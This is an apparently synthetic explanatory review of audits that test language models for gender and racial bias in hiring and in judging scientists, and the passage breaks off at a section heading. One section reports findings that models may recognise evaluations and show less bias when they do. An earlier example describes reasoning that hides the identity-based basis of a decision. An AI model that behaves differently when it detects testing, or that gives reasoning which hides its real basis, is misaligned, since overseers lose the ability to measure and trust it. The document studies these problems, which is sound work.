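# Do language models reproduce gender, racial and occupational stereotypes when they judge people's abilities?

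## What counts as a biased judgement of ability

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies use them to answer questions, draft documents and sort job applications. Some of this work involves judging what a person can do, such as whether a candidate deserves an interview, what salary fits an applicant or who would make a good scientist. Researchers have tested whether the answers change with a person's gender or race when the qualifications stay the same. Their findings conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because the word "bias" has several meanings.

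Karvonen and Marks (2025) give an example in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They showed Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. The résumé described a military IT specialist with about twenty years of experience and a degree in electrical engineering. The prompt described a job at Meta, included a warning against discrimination and stated that only 20 of more than 200 applicants could get an interview. The model answered yes for "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and no for "Todd Baker (He/him)". Its written reasoning raised much the same concerns about both, such as a career spent in government and a résumé format that needed polish, but it called Williams's skills transferable and gave the concerns as its reasons for rejecting Baker.

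One pair like this proves little. The two names differ in both race and gender, so nobody can tell which mattered. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a model can also return different outputs to identical requests. Totals across many résumés are better evidence. In a scenario where the model recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the reasoning texts mentioned race or gender.

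### Where a stereotype could enter a model

Developers build a language model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, written mostly by people, and at each point assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, which means lowering the average of −log p(next fragment | preceding text). This procedure does not distinguish facts from prejudices. If "she" follows "the nurse" more often than "he" does in the text, training pushes the model to favour "she" because that reduces its average error. The model learns the ratio in the text, which may differ from the ratio of women to men among nurses in hospitals. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests.

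Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, have people or other programs rate its outputs, and then adjust it to favour the kinds of output that score well.

This later stage could add a stereotype if raters prefer answers that fit their own assumptions. It could also hide one if the model stops making openly sexist statements, which raters mark down, but the association behind them still influences answers that look harmless. Keita and colleagues cite some evidence for this second possibility from Bai and others (2025), who found that models passed explicit tests of prejudice but still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

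Post-training might reverse a bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that their 2023 model favoured White-sounding names, while later models favoured Black-sounding names or neither. They suggest that post-training first overcorrected for a pattern in the pretraining text and later moved models back towards neutrality. This is still a hypothesis, because they tested finished assistants, not the base models, and included only one model from 2023.

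### Four things that people call bias

A stereotype is a general belief linking a group to a trait or an occupation, applied to an individual. The definition includes applying the belief to an individual because a belief about a group can be true. For example, most nurses are women, so a model that says this when asked is correct and needs no fixing. Karvonen and Marks make a similar distinction about their own method, which edits a model's internal activity so that race and gender stop influencing interview decisions. They accept that the edited model may still link nursing with caregiving and, through caregiving, with gender.

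Describing people by a stereotype is different from judging their ability. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) reports a two-part audit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one part, the researchers had the model score résumés under 32 names across ten occupations. In the other, they had it write résumés for fictitious candidates, and the ones it wrote for women showed less experience. This harmed no real applicant, but the model used a stereotype about women as a group to fill in missing details about individuals.

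In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) treat such patterns as representational associations and distinguish them from allocational effects, which change who gets what. They object that audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that these links change any decision. The objection seems fair. A model could write timid reference letters for women and yet score women's résumés higher than men's, so we would learn little about one behaviour by testing the other.

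Another kind of bias is a different verdict on the same evidence, as in the case of Williams and Baker. The model's verdict is some function *f*(*e*, *g*), where *e* is the evidence of a person's qualifications and *g* is an identity cue. An identity cue is anything in a prompt or résumé that signals gender or race, such as a name, a pronoun or a membership. Equal treatment requires that changing only the cue leaves the verdict unchanged, so *f*(*e*, *g*) = *f*(*e*, *g′*) for any two cues *g* and *g′*.

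The last of these is unequal outcomes in real hiring, which depend on much more than the model, including who applies, what the employer asks for, and whether a recruiter follows the model's recommendation. An employer can therefore still hire few women when the model scores candidates fairly, and a skewed score does no harm if nobody uses it.

### Which of these break an equal-treatment standard

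US law has a detailed version of this standard. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that an employer engages in "disparate treatment" if the decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race or sex, whatever the motive. Economists distinguish an employer who dislikes a group from one who uses the group's average to guess an individual's productivity, but the law typically treats both as disparate treatment. Federal guidance specifically rules out hiring decisions based on stereotypes.

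Under an equal-treatment standard, a fact about nurses becomes a bias when it changes the judgement of a particular man who has applied for a nursing job with the same record as a woman. The standard requires a screener to ignore group averages even if they carry information that the résumé lacks, in which case its predictions of performance would be slightly less accurate.

Under this standard, a model is biased if it judges the same evidence differently for different groups, but not if it reports an accurate statistic about them. A stereotyped description of a fictitious person does not harm applicants, but stereotyping a real candidate in a summary for a recruiter is unequal treatment. Unequal hiring outcomes count as bias only where unequal treatment caused them.

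A gap in favour of Black candidates or women also breaches this standard, just as the opposite gap does, and Gao and colleagues conclude that neither is desirable in a screener. Someone who judges by group outcomes might defend a tilt towards a disadvantaged group as an offset to discrimination elsewhere. That defence is hard to apply to Karvonen and Marks's tests, because in one prompt they explicitly told the models to avoid discriminating in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

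The main reason to count unequal group outcomes is that equal treatment takes the evidence as given. Suppose an employer demands a certificate that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants hold. Changing the name on an application makes no difference, so *f* depends on *e* alone and the standard is met. Men still pass one and a half times as often as women. If the certificate has little to do with the job, women are losing interviews for no good reason, and a test that only swaps names can't detect this. American regulators do pursue such cases. Kline and colleagues mention a 2019 suit against a trucking company over a physical abilities test that, the government alleged, had a disparate impact on women.

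It is also not always possible to separate *e* from *g*. In one version of their test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added only membership of a college's alumni network. Several models then favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A college is legitimate information on a résumé, but it also signals race. Karvonen and Marks concede that it may signal prestige or region too, but an edit designed to neutralise race reduced the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

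The weakness of the outcome standard is that a difference in pass rates does not by itself show that the screener did anything wrong, since the groups who applied may have differed in relevant experience. The dispute over this standard is usually about whether employers should be held responsible for differences that arose before anyone applied, and measuring a language model cannot settle that. US agencies use a rough test called the four-fifths rule, which flags a selection step when one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

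### How human employers behave

Any gap in a model's verdicts needs a benchmark, and the obvious one is the behaviour of the people who would otherwise read the applications. Economists have measured that behaviour by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names.

The best-known experiment is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The two economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. Half the résumés had distinctively White names and half had distinctively African-American ones, which the economists chose from Massachusetts birth records and checked in a street survey. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every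 15 with African-American names. White names therefore received 50% more callbacks, roughly the increase that eight extra years of experience would have brought. Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names.

The 2004 experiment also bears more directly on ability because it varied the quality of the résumés. Researchers typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés in response to each advertisement. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for White names and by less for African-American names, so the racial gap widened as qualifications improved.

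Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs, with a Black name on one and a White name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days.

Later papers give different figures for the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found. Keita and colleagues give 2.1 points, which is Kline and colleagues' own headline average. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 and describe it as the gap that remains after adjusting for employer and occupation. In Kline and colleagues' paper, 1.6 points is instead one estimate of the standard deviation of the gap across firms, and also the racial gap within a reference group of men under 40 whose résumés listed no clubs, pronouns or associate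 degree. The right figure to compare with an average gap in a language model is 2.1. Gao and colleagues reported that the 2.12-point gap in their 2023 model exceeded the human one, but it matches the human average of 2.1.

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Nearly 5,000 | More than 83,000 |
| Callback gap, White minus Black | About 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
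| Gap relative to the Black callback rate | About 50% | 9% |
| Black rate as a share of the White rate | About 67% | About 92% |

The callback gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are put forward for interview. The two experiments differ much less on this measure than on the proportional one, largely because employers in the later experiment responded to many more applications overall. The bottom row shows that standards of bias can disagree. Applied to the callback rates, the four-fifths rule would flag the 2004 result and pass the 2022 one, although random assignment of names means that both reflect unequal treatment of comparable applicants.

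The average gender gap in the 2022 experiment was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out anything much above 0.6 points. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. Employers tended to favour women for jobs that involved dealing with customers and men for jobs that required manual skills, a pattern that Kline and colleagues think may reflect stereotypes about male and female work. An average over many jobs can completely hide such unequal treatment, whether by a company or a model.

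Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring is widespread and has changed little over time. The two American experiments have limits as a benchmark for language models. They record only whether an employer contacted the applicant, which is the first step in hiring, and they cover mostly junior or routine jobs. Neither measures how people judge scientists or set pay.

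The evidence on language models themselves comes from single prompts (including a 2022 request for ChatGPT to write code that picks out good scientists), controlled experiments on matched candidates, and indirect tests of association. Other studies compare versions of a model or try to correct the bias, and a few records show what hiring systems have done in practice.

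## How a paired audit measures bias

Most controlled experiments on language models and hiring are paired audits. In a paired audit, researchers give the same model two profiles that are identical except for an identity cue, then compare its answers. The method comes from field experiments on human employers, with a model replacing the employer. Gao and colleagues ran a large audit of fourteen models with a simple design.

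### Building and running the pairs

The researchers drew 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs from the database of Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. They identified entry-level jobs by words such as "analyst" or "assistant" in the title, and matched the mix of employers to the one in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They excluded one posting because it was missing information, which left 6,006.

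The audit used four pairs of fictitious candidates for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. One name came at random from a list of distinctively Black names and the other from a list of distinctively White names.

The prompt told the model to act as an HR manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". The model received the profile along with the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, but no description of the work or its requirements. Each candidate went into a separate request, so the model never saw the two side by side.

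The researchers also fixed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable next word, so in principle the same request gets the same answer every time. They used the same prompt for every model and discarded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

### From answers to a gap

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted about 91% of the profiles. In 22,628 pairs it gave both candidates the same answer. The other 1,396 pairs (5.8%) were discordant, meaning the model accepted one profile and rejected the other. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443.

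Let *N* be the number of pairs, *a* the number in which both candidates got a yes, *b* the number in which only the White-named candidate did, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The callback gap is the White rate minus the Black rate:

gap = (*a* + *b*)/*N* − (*a* + *c*)/*N* = (*b* − *c*)/*N* = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 ≈ 0.0212

The gap is therefore 2.12 percentage points. The term *a* cancels, so only discordant pairs show the direction of a bias. Pairs with matching answers show how lenient the model is, and they affect the gap only through *N*. Because this model was so lenient, the gap looks larger relative to rejections than to acceptances. The model rejected about 10% of the Black-named profiles and 8% of the White-named ones.

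Could chance have produced a split of 953 to 443? If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be a fair coin toss. The expected count would be 698 on each side, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too high. McNemar's test puts the same comparison into one number:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

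The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would turn up about one time in twenty, and a value near 186 would almost never turn up.

The coin-toss argument treats the pairs as independent, but they may not be, because four pairs share each posting. If the model's decision on a job is close, several of that job's pairs may give the same result. In the extreme case, where all four always gave the same result, the 24,024 pairs would hold only as much information as 6,006 independent pairs, and the true margin of error would be twice the calculated one.

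To account for the clustering of pairs within postings, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their own sample, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. In this case, a calculation that ignores the clustering gives the same interval to two decimals.

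### Scores, forced choices, rankings and salaries

A yes-or-no answer resembles a real decision, but it gives little detail, and if a model says yes to nearly everyone, few pairs can differ. Chen and Xiao (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond the Name* when they tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of them shortlisted every candidate.

With numerical scores, an auditor can detect a shift too small to change any decision. The auditor averages the score difference within each pair, so a pair can contribute even if both candidates would pass. When Chen and Xiao compared résumés that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds, the scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. An employer would hardly notice that difference, except perhaps when taking only the top few from a very large pool.

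Other audits put two candidates in one prompt and make the model pick one. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, argues that this brings out biases that stay hidden when a model sees one CV at a time. In Rozado's tests, 22 models showed a clear gender preference in forced choices, but when they rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the scores differed negligibly. These results are compatible because a forced choice counts even a slight preference as a full win, so it shows the direction of a preference well but is a poor measure of its strength.

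Forbidding ties can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Chen and Xiao forbade ties in one version of their test and found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against Anglo profiles, which would look like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared. They attribute the disparity to the order of the résumés and to the models' tendency to choose résumés with more content.

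In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat declining to choose as the correct answer when two candidates are equally qualified. Most of the models they tested picked someone in more than 10% of such pairs, sometimes giving "better formatting" as the reason when the formatting was similar.

Rankings extend the comparison to a longer list, and the auditor checks how often each group reaches the top places. This is closer to how a recruiter with a hundred applications might use a model. However, a model's pairwise choices may not form a ranking. The model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case, as Castleman and colleagues note, there is no top candidate.

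Salary estimates have a natural unit and no upper limit. Keita and colleagues had models estimate pay for matched versions of the same résumé, then compared each candidate's estimates across versions. These estimates are harder to interpret than interview decisions, since a model might lower its estimate for a woman because it predicts that employers will pay her less, without rating her ability any lower. The same study also collected job recommendations and written rationales, and the size of the gender difference varied with the type of output. An audit result is therefore specific to both the model and the outcome measured.

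### How opposite gaps cancel

Any of these outcomes can mislead if the auditor reports only an average. In a made-up example, a model screens 1,000 pairs of candidates for each of two jobs, with one woman and one man in every pair.

| Job | Pairs | Only the woman accepted | Only the man accepted | Gap, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | +4 points |
| Electrician | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | −4 points |
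| Both together | 2,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 points |

McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 19 for each job, which is strong evidence of bias, but practically zero when the two jobs are pooled. The 160 discordant pairs suggest a problem, but random variation in the answers would also produce discordant pairs in equal numbers on both sides. The auditor has to break the results down by job to tell which it is.

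Castleman and colleagues found gaps in favour of women and Black candidates in some occupations, but the gaps were smaller or reversed for a German-speaking sales role. An average across occupations can hide such differences, and a group's average score can also hide how widely its scores vary. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites work that separates a shift in a group's average score from a change in the spread of its scores. Two groups with the same average can fare very differently if only the highest scorers get an interview.

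Breaking results down adds comparisons, and each one is another chance for a fluke. Because Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, they also checked their results against a stricter significance threshold, 0.0036 instead of the usual 0.05.

### What else changes with the name

A name can suggest more than race and gender. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, showed 30 names to ten volunteers, who recognised the intended race every time. The volunteers also read Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of their ratings, and never did so for White-coded names. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that people with Hispanic-coded names were foreign-born. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age.

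A gap between names may therefore be a response to class, age or perceived nationality. Auditors can reduce the problem by having people rate the names beforehand, choosing names that match on perceived status and stating the same age in both profiles. They can also try another cue, such as a pronoun or a membership, which is an important check because results can depend on the cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the choice of cue could change even the direction of the measured bias. Anyone who wants to explain or remove a gap needs to know whether the model responded to a name because it sounded Black or because it sounded poor, though the difference may matter little to a rejected applicant,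 since neither is a qualification.

Individual names can have effects of their own. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured certain names even after they controlled for gender. An audit with only a few names per group can't separate these effects from a group effect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit of judgements about company founders that used three names for each combination of gender and origin and repeated every configuration 25 times. Repetition reduces the random variation in the results for those names, but it doesn't increase the number of names tested. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group, which makes it much less likely that a few unusual names would distort the result.

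Names also differ in how many tokens they contain. Tokens are the whole words or fragments of words in which models process text. A common name may be a single token while a rare one breaks into three or four, and names distinctive of a minority are often rarer in the training text. Keita and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the number of tokens can itself affect results. Auditors can address this by comparing names with equal token counts, but they must redo the count for each model family because different families divide text differently.

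The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In a study that Keita and colleagues cite, acceptance rates shifted across 820 templates for a hiring email. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so wording cannot explain a difference within a pair, but another prompt might produce a different gap. Researchers can check for this by running the audit with several prompts. Castleman and colleagues tried three variants and got similar results.

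*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports a more aggressive audit, designed to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". Race and gender gaps stayed very small. The audit found a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of it came from how the researcher had built the résumés, and such flaws can be mistaken for bias in the model.

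### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose a candidate because of their place in the order. It affects any audit that puts two or more people in one prompt. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and the preference for first place was significant in 21 of the 22 models. If the man always came first, position bias alone would look like a strong preference for men.

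Audits usually swap the names between CVs so that the effects of CV content and order aren't mistaken for bias. Rozado presented every pair of CVs twice and exchanged the male and female names between them, so each gender appeared once in each position and once on each CV. Even neutral labels had to be swapped, because models chose "Candidate A" slightly more often than "Candidate B".

Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones, so a fixed correction for being listed first would not remove the order bias. With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini often preferred the middle one. These order effects were mostly larger than the effects of gender.

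Swapping the candidates' order balances out its effect on average, but it can hide a real preference. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose a model scores candidate A at 5 and B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. A wins 5.2 to 5.1 when listed first, and B wins 5.3 to 5 when listed first. Each candidate wins once, so the model appears indifferent although it prefers B.

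They recover the preference by raising the temperature to 1 and asking many times. In the example, this adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value. When listed first, A wins 62.5% of the time and B wins 87.5%. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of comparisons. In one of their actual résumé comparisons, repeated sampling showed that a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one candidate as the other.

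Ten candidates can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders, so an auditor using longer lists has to shuffle them at random instead of testing every order. Order also matters more in longer lists. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy dropped sharply as the right résumé moved down the list. An auditor can remove order effects by scoring every résumé in a separate request and comparing the scores afterwards, a procedure described in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), but this never tests how the model compares candidates directly.

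### Random variation and weak tests

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Morla and colleagues sent the same request to a locally run model three times at that setting and got two different decisions, which they attributed to small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. Commercial models, whose temperature they could not set, varied much more. Anthropic's Haiku gave the same score on about 35% of repeated requests.

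Random changes of this kind should favor each side equally often, so they don't create a gap across thousands of pairs, but they do add discordant pairs. Some of the 443 cases in which GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the Black-named candidate may be random, and others may reflect a reaction to particular names. Repeating identical requests shows how much the answers vary by chance.

The spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups should be compared with the spread that six groups would show from random variation alone. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues instead divided this spread by the typical difference between two identical runs. They read the resulting ratio, about 2.4, as substantial bias. But six random draws have more chances than two to produce an extreme value, so the ratio would average about 2.25 even without bias, and this mismatch accounted for nearly all of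 the apparent bias.

When an audit finds no gap, the model may be fair or the test may be unable to detect one. Auditors can check the test with a positive control, a case where they already know what it should find. *Minimal But Conditional* criticises earlier studies for rarely including one. Morla and colleagues programmed a dummy screener to take 25 points off candidates with Black female-coded names, then confirmed that their software detected the penalty. This checks the calculations, but not whether a real model's scores depend on the résumés.

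A model's equal treatment of two groups is not very reassuring if it cannot distinguish a strong candidate from a weaker one. To test for this, Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in no more than half of the pairs separated by a single qualification, mostly because it declined to choose.

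Sample size also affects how small a bias an audit can detect. With 24 hiring profiles and two runs each, Morla and colleagues calculate a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the run-to-run variation, but only 66% for a shift of 0.5. A null result from that design rules out a large bias with some confidence, but not a moderate one. The audit by Gao and colleagues is far more sensitive, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

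### When a model recognises the test

Paired audits are useful only if models behave in them as they would at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. In a donation experiment described in *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models outright that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and measured bias fell greatly for almost all of them. If models also show less bias when they recognise a hiring audit, the audit understates their bias at work.

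The evidence is mixed, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Without the added note, most models in the donation experiment showed little or no clear sign of suspecting a test.

Sending each résumé in a separate request makes the audit harder to detect, because the model never sees two résumés that differ only in the name. Realistic postings and résumés presumably help too. An auditor can also run part of the audit twice, with and without a note identifying it as a test. A large difference between the results would suggest that they depend on how the model interprets the situation, although the note might also simply act as a reminder to be fair.

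## Judgements about scientists

Public interest in how language models judge scientific ability dates largely from December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Steven Piantadosi, a computational cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the chatbot to write a short Python function that would decide from a person's race and gender whether they would make a good scientist. ChatGPT returned code that accepted only white men. Piantadosi posted the result on Twitter, where it went viral.

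ChatGPT already had safeguards against openly discriminatory content, but the unusual format of the request produced an answer that a direct question might not have. According to The Story Exchange, an online news outlet, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman replied to the thread, advising Piantadosi to give the answer a "thumbs down", which sends feedback to the developers. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Piantadosi thought the problem lay in how such models are structured.

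The same article quotes Maya Ackerman, an AI professor at Santa Clara University, who compared the models to a mirror held up to a sexist world. The comparison explains where the association came from, but the code was more extreme than that world. Authors with Asian names are the largest ethnic group in American physics journals, for example, and the code would have rejected all of them.

### The limits of a single transcript

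Piantadosi's transcript shows that ChatGPT could produce this answer, but not how often it does. People also post striking results on social media and discard dull ones, so readers of a viral screenshot can't tell how many attempts failed to produce the same result. If a prompt produces an offensive answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, and 1,000 users each try it once, the chance that at least one of them sees that answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

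The request also presupposed that race and gender matter. Code that ignored both would have looked like a failure to do the task, so the obvious way to comply was to discriminate in some way. But Piantadosi did not specify which groups the function should favour, so the model's choice of groups is more informative than the fact that it discriminated.

Even so, the prompt is a poor test of unequal treatment, because it contained two identity cues and no evidence of ability. A model could rely on a stereotype when given nothing else and still score two real scientists identically. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind that version of ChatGPT, so repeating the prompt today tests a different system.

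Later viral examples have similar weaknesses, although some people did more to check them. Kotek's *gender bias in chatgpt* (April 2023) described a test built on the ambiguous sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late." Asked who was late, ChatGPT chose the nurse, but it chose the doctor when the pronoun was "he". The original screenshot showed all four versions of the question in one conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Other users then got the same pattern in fresh conversations and with other occupations.

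Repetition made the finding more credible, but measuring an error rate required a larger set of questions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias, a standard collection of such sentences whose questions have correct answers. Kotek reports that GPT-3.5 got 34% wrong when the correct answer went against a gender stereotype and 12% wrong when it fitted one. The figures for GPT-4 were 26% and 8%. These errors in reading sentences don't show how either model would rate a doctor's competence.

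For Scientific American's *Even ChatGPT Says ChatGPT Is Racially Biased*, the clinical psychologist Craig Piers asked ChatGPT for short crime stories containing the words "crime", "knife" and "police" and either "black" or "white", then had it rate how threatening its own stories were. After six repetitions, the "black" stories averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the "white" ones 2.6. The gap may have as much to do with darkness as with race, because both words are also colours. ChatGPT wrote about blackened alleyways and black leather jackets in one sample story and about snow in the other.

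### Asking for leading researchers

A more systematic approach is to ask models to name real scientists and compare the lists with publication records. One group's interest in this question began when Lisette Espín-Noboa, a computer scientist at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, was looking for keynote speakers for a workshop in 2021. Google Scholar, which ranks researchers by citations, returned page after page of men. In Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, she recalls considering language models as an alternative, but first wanting to know whether they were also biased towards men.

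*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025), this group's first audit, covered six open-weight models from Meta, Google and Mistral. The researchers asked the models for the top 5 or top 100 physicists, experts in two subfields, physicists active in two different decades, and early-career or senior physicists. They repeated each request three times a day for a month and checked the names against about 468,000 authors in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). They used software to guess each person's gender and ethnicity from the name.

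Four of the six models named only men when asked for the five most influential physicists, but a short list from a male-dominated field will often be all male. In condensed matter and materials physics, the largest APS subfield, 14% of authors are women, so five names drawn at random would all be men 47% of the time (0.86⁵). Repeating the question for a month adds little evidence, because at temperature zero these four models returned the same or nearly the same five names every time, which in effect gives only one list per model.

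Across all tasks, the models roughly reproduced the gender mix of APS authors. Most models named a somewhat higher share of men and a slightly higher share of women than there are among APS authors. Both shares could be higher because the models named a smaller share of people whose gender the software could not infer from their names. On this evidence, the models reproduced the existing shortage of women in physics but did not clearly make it worse.

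The ethnic pattern was stronger. All six models named too few scholars with Asian names and too many with White names. Most also named slightly too many with Black and Latino names. Scholars based in the United States made up about 30% of APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

It is harder to say whether this amounts to bias in judging ability. Barolo and colleagues compared the lists with everyone who had published in the journals since 1893, but the most influential physicists are not typical of that group. Those on the top-5 lists ranked above the 90th percentile for publications and citations, as they should. A fairer comparison would be with scholars of equal standing. If Asian physicists were listed less often than White physicists with the same citation record, that would be unequal treatment, but a comparison with the whole population cannot distinguish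 this from a preference for famous physicists.

In one task, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the name, the researchers gave the models a person and asked for a "statistical twin", meaning a physicist with a similar academic profile. When the person was a randomly chosen physicist with a Spanish name, all the Llama models suggested scholars with Latino names. The two largest Llama models named disproportionately many women when the reference person was a woman. Asked for the physics twin of Kamala Harris, who has no academic profile in physics, Llama 3.1 70B returned women of colour who were prominent in their fields. Gemma 2 was the only model to decline and ask what "twin" meant. The models evidently used names in place of careers, but many of the people they suggested were not real physicists, so the results reflect loose association more than considered assessment.

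### Newer models and longer lists

Two follow-ups kept the main title and widened the range of models. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, repeated the physics tasks on 22 models between December 2025 and January 2026. They scored each list in two ways. Parity measures how closely a list matches the population:

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is a group's share of the list, *q* is its share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups. Diversity measures how evenly the list is spread across groups, regardless of the population. One measure can improve while the other worsens, as in a hypothetical field with 20% women.

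| List of ten names | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No women | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two women | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Five women | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An all-male list scores better on parity than a balanced one, so neither parity nor diversity can measure fairness on its own. The table also helps to explain why diversity rose but parity hardly changed when Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for 100 physicists with equal numbers of men and women. Those lists also contained more names that matched no real physicist in the records, and requests for only women had the lowest accuracy of all the gender prompts. Model size and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to diversity or parity. Letting Google's Gemini models search the web reduced gender and ethnic diversity.

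The largest audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), went beyond physics, covering six disciplines from biology to sociology. It used 928,800 queries to test 43 models across three languages and five countries. Each prompt described the user as either a recruiter or a doctoral student looking for an adviser, gave the user's country, and asked for one, five or ten professors.

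The wording of the request mattered far more than the choice of model. For four measures of representation the researchers examined closely, the choice of model accounted for only 2–7% of the variation their analysis could explain. The user's stated country had the largest effect on ethnic diversity, and requests that named Japan produced the most homogeneous lists. Asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that this increase is arithmetic and not a sign of fairer selection. In the invented field above, a list of one scores 0.80 if it names a man and 0.20 if it names a woman. Lists of one chosen at random would therefore average 0.68, while random lists of ten would average about 0.90.

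Even a perfectly fair model could not have reached the maximum of 4 on the combined parity score, because a third of the prompts asked for a single name. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that seven models that did comparatively well on both accuracy and representation still fell well short of full representativeness, with scores of 2.2 to 2.4.

Audits of recommended papers have found weaker demographic patterns than audits of recommended people. In *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024), the gender mix of recommended authors was almost identical to the real one. ChatGPT and the Chinese model GLM named slightly fewer White authors than expected and slightly more Asian and Latino ones, the reverse of the ethnic pattern in the physics lists, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both kinds of audit found that models prefer prominence. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian,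 Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured highly cited papers and larger author teams, as well as more recent work.

### Changing the author of a paper

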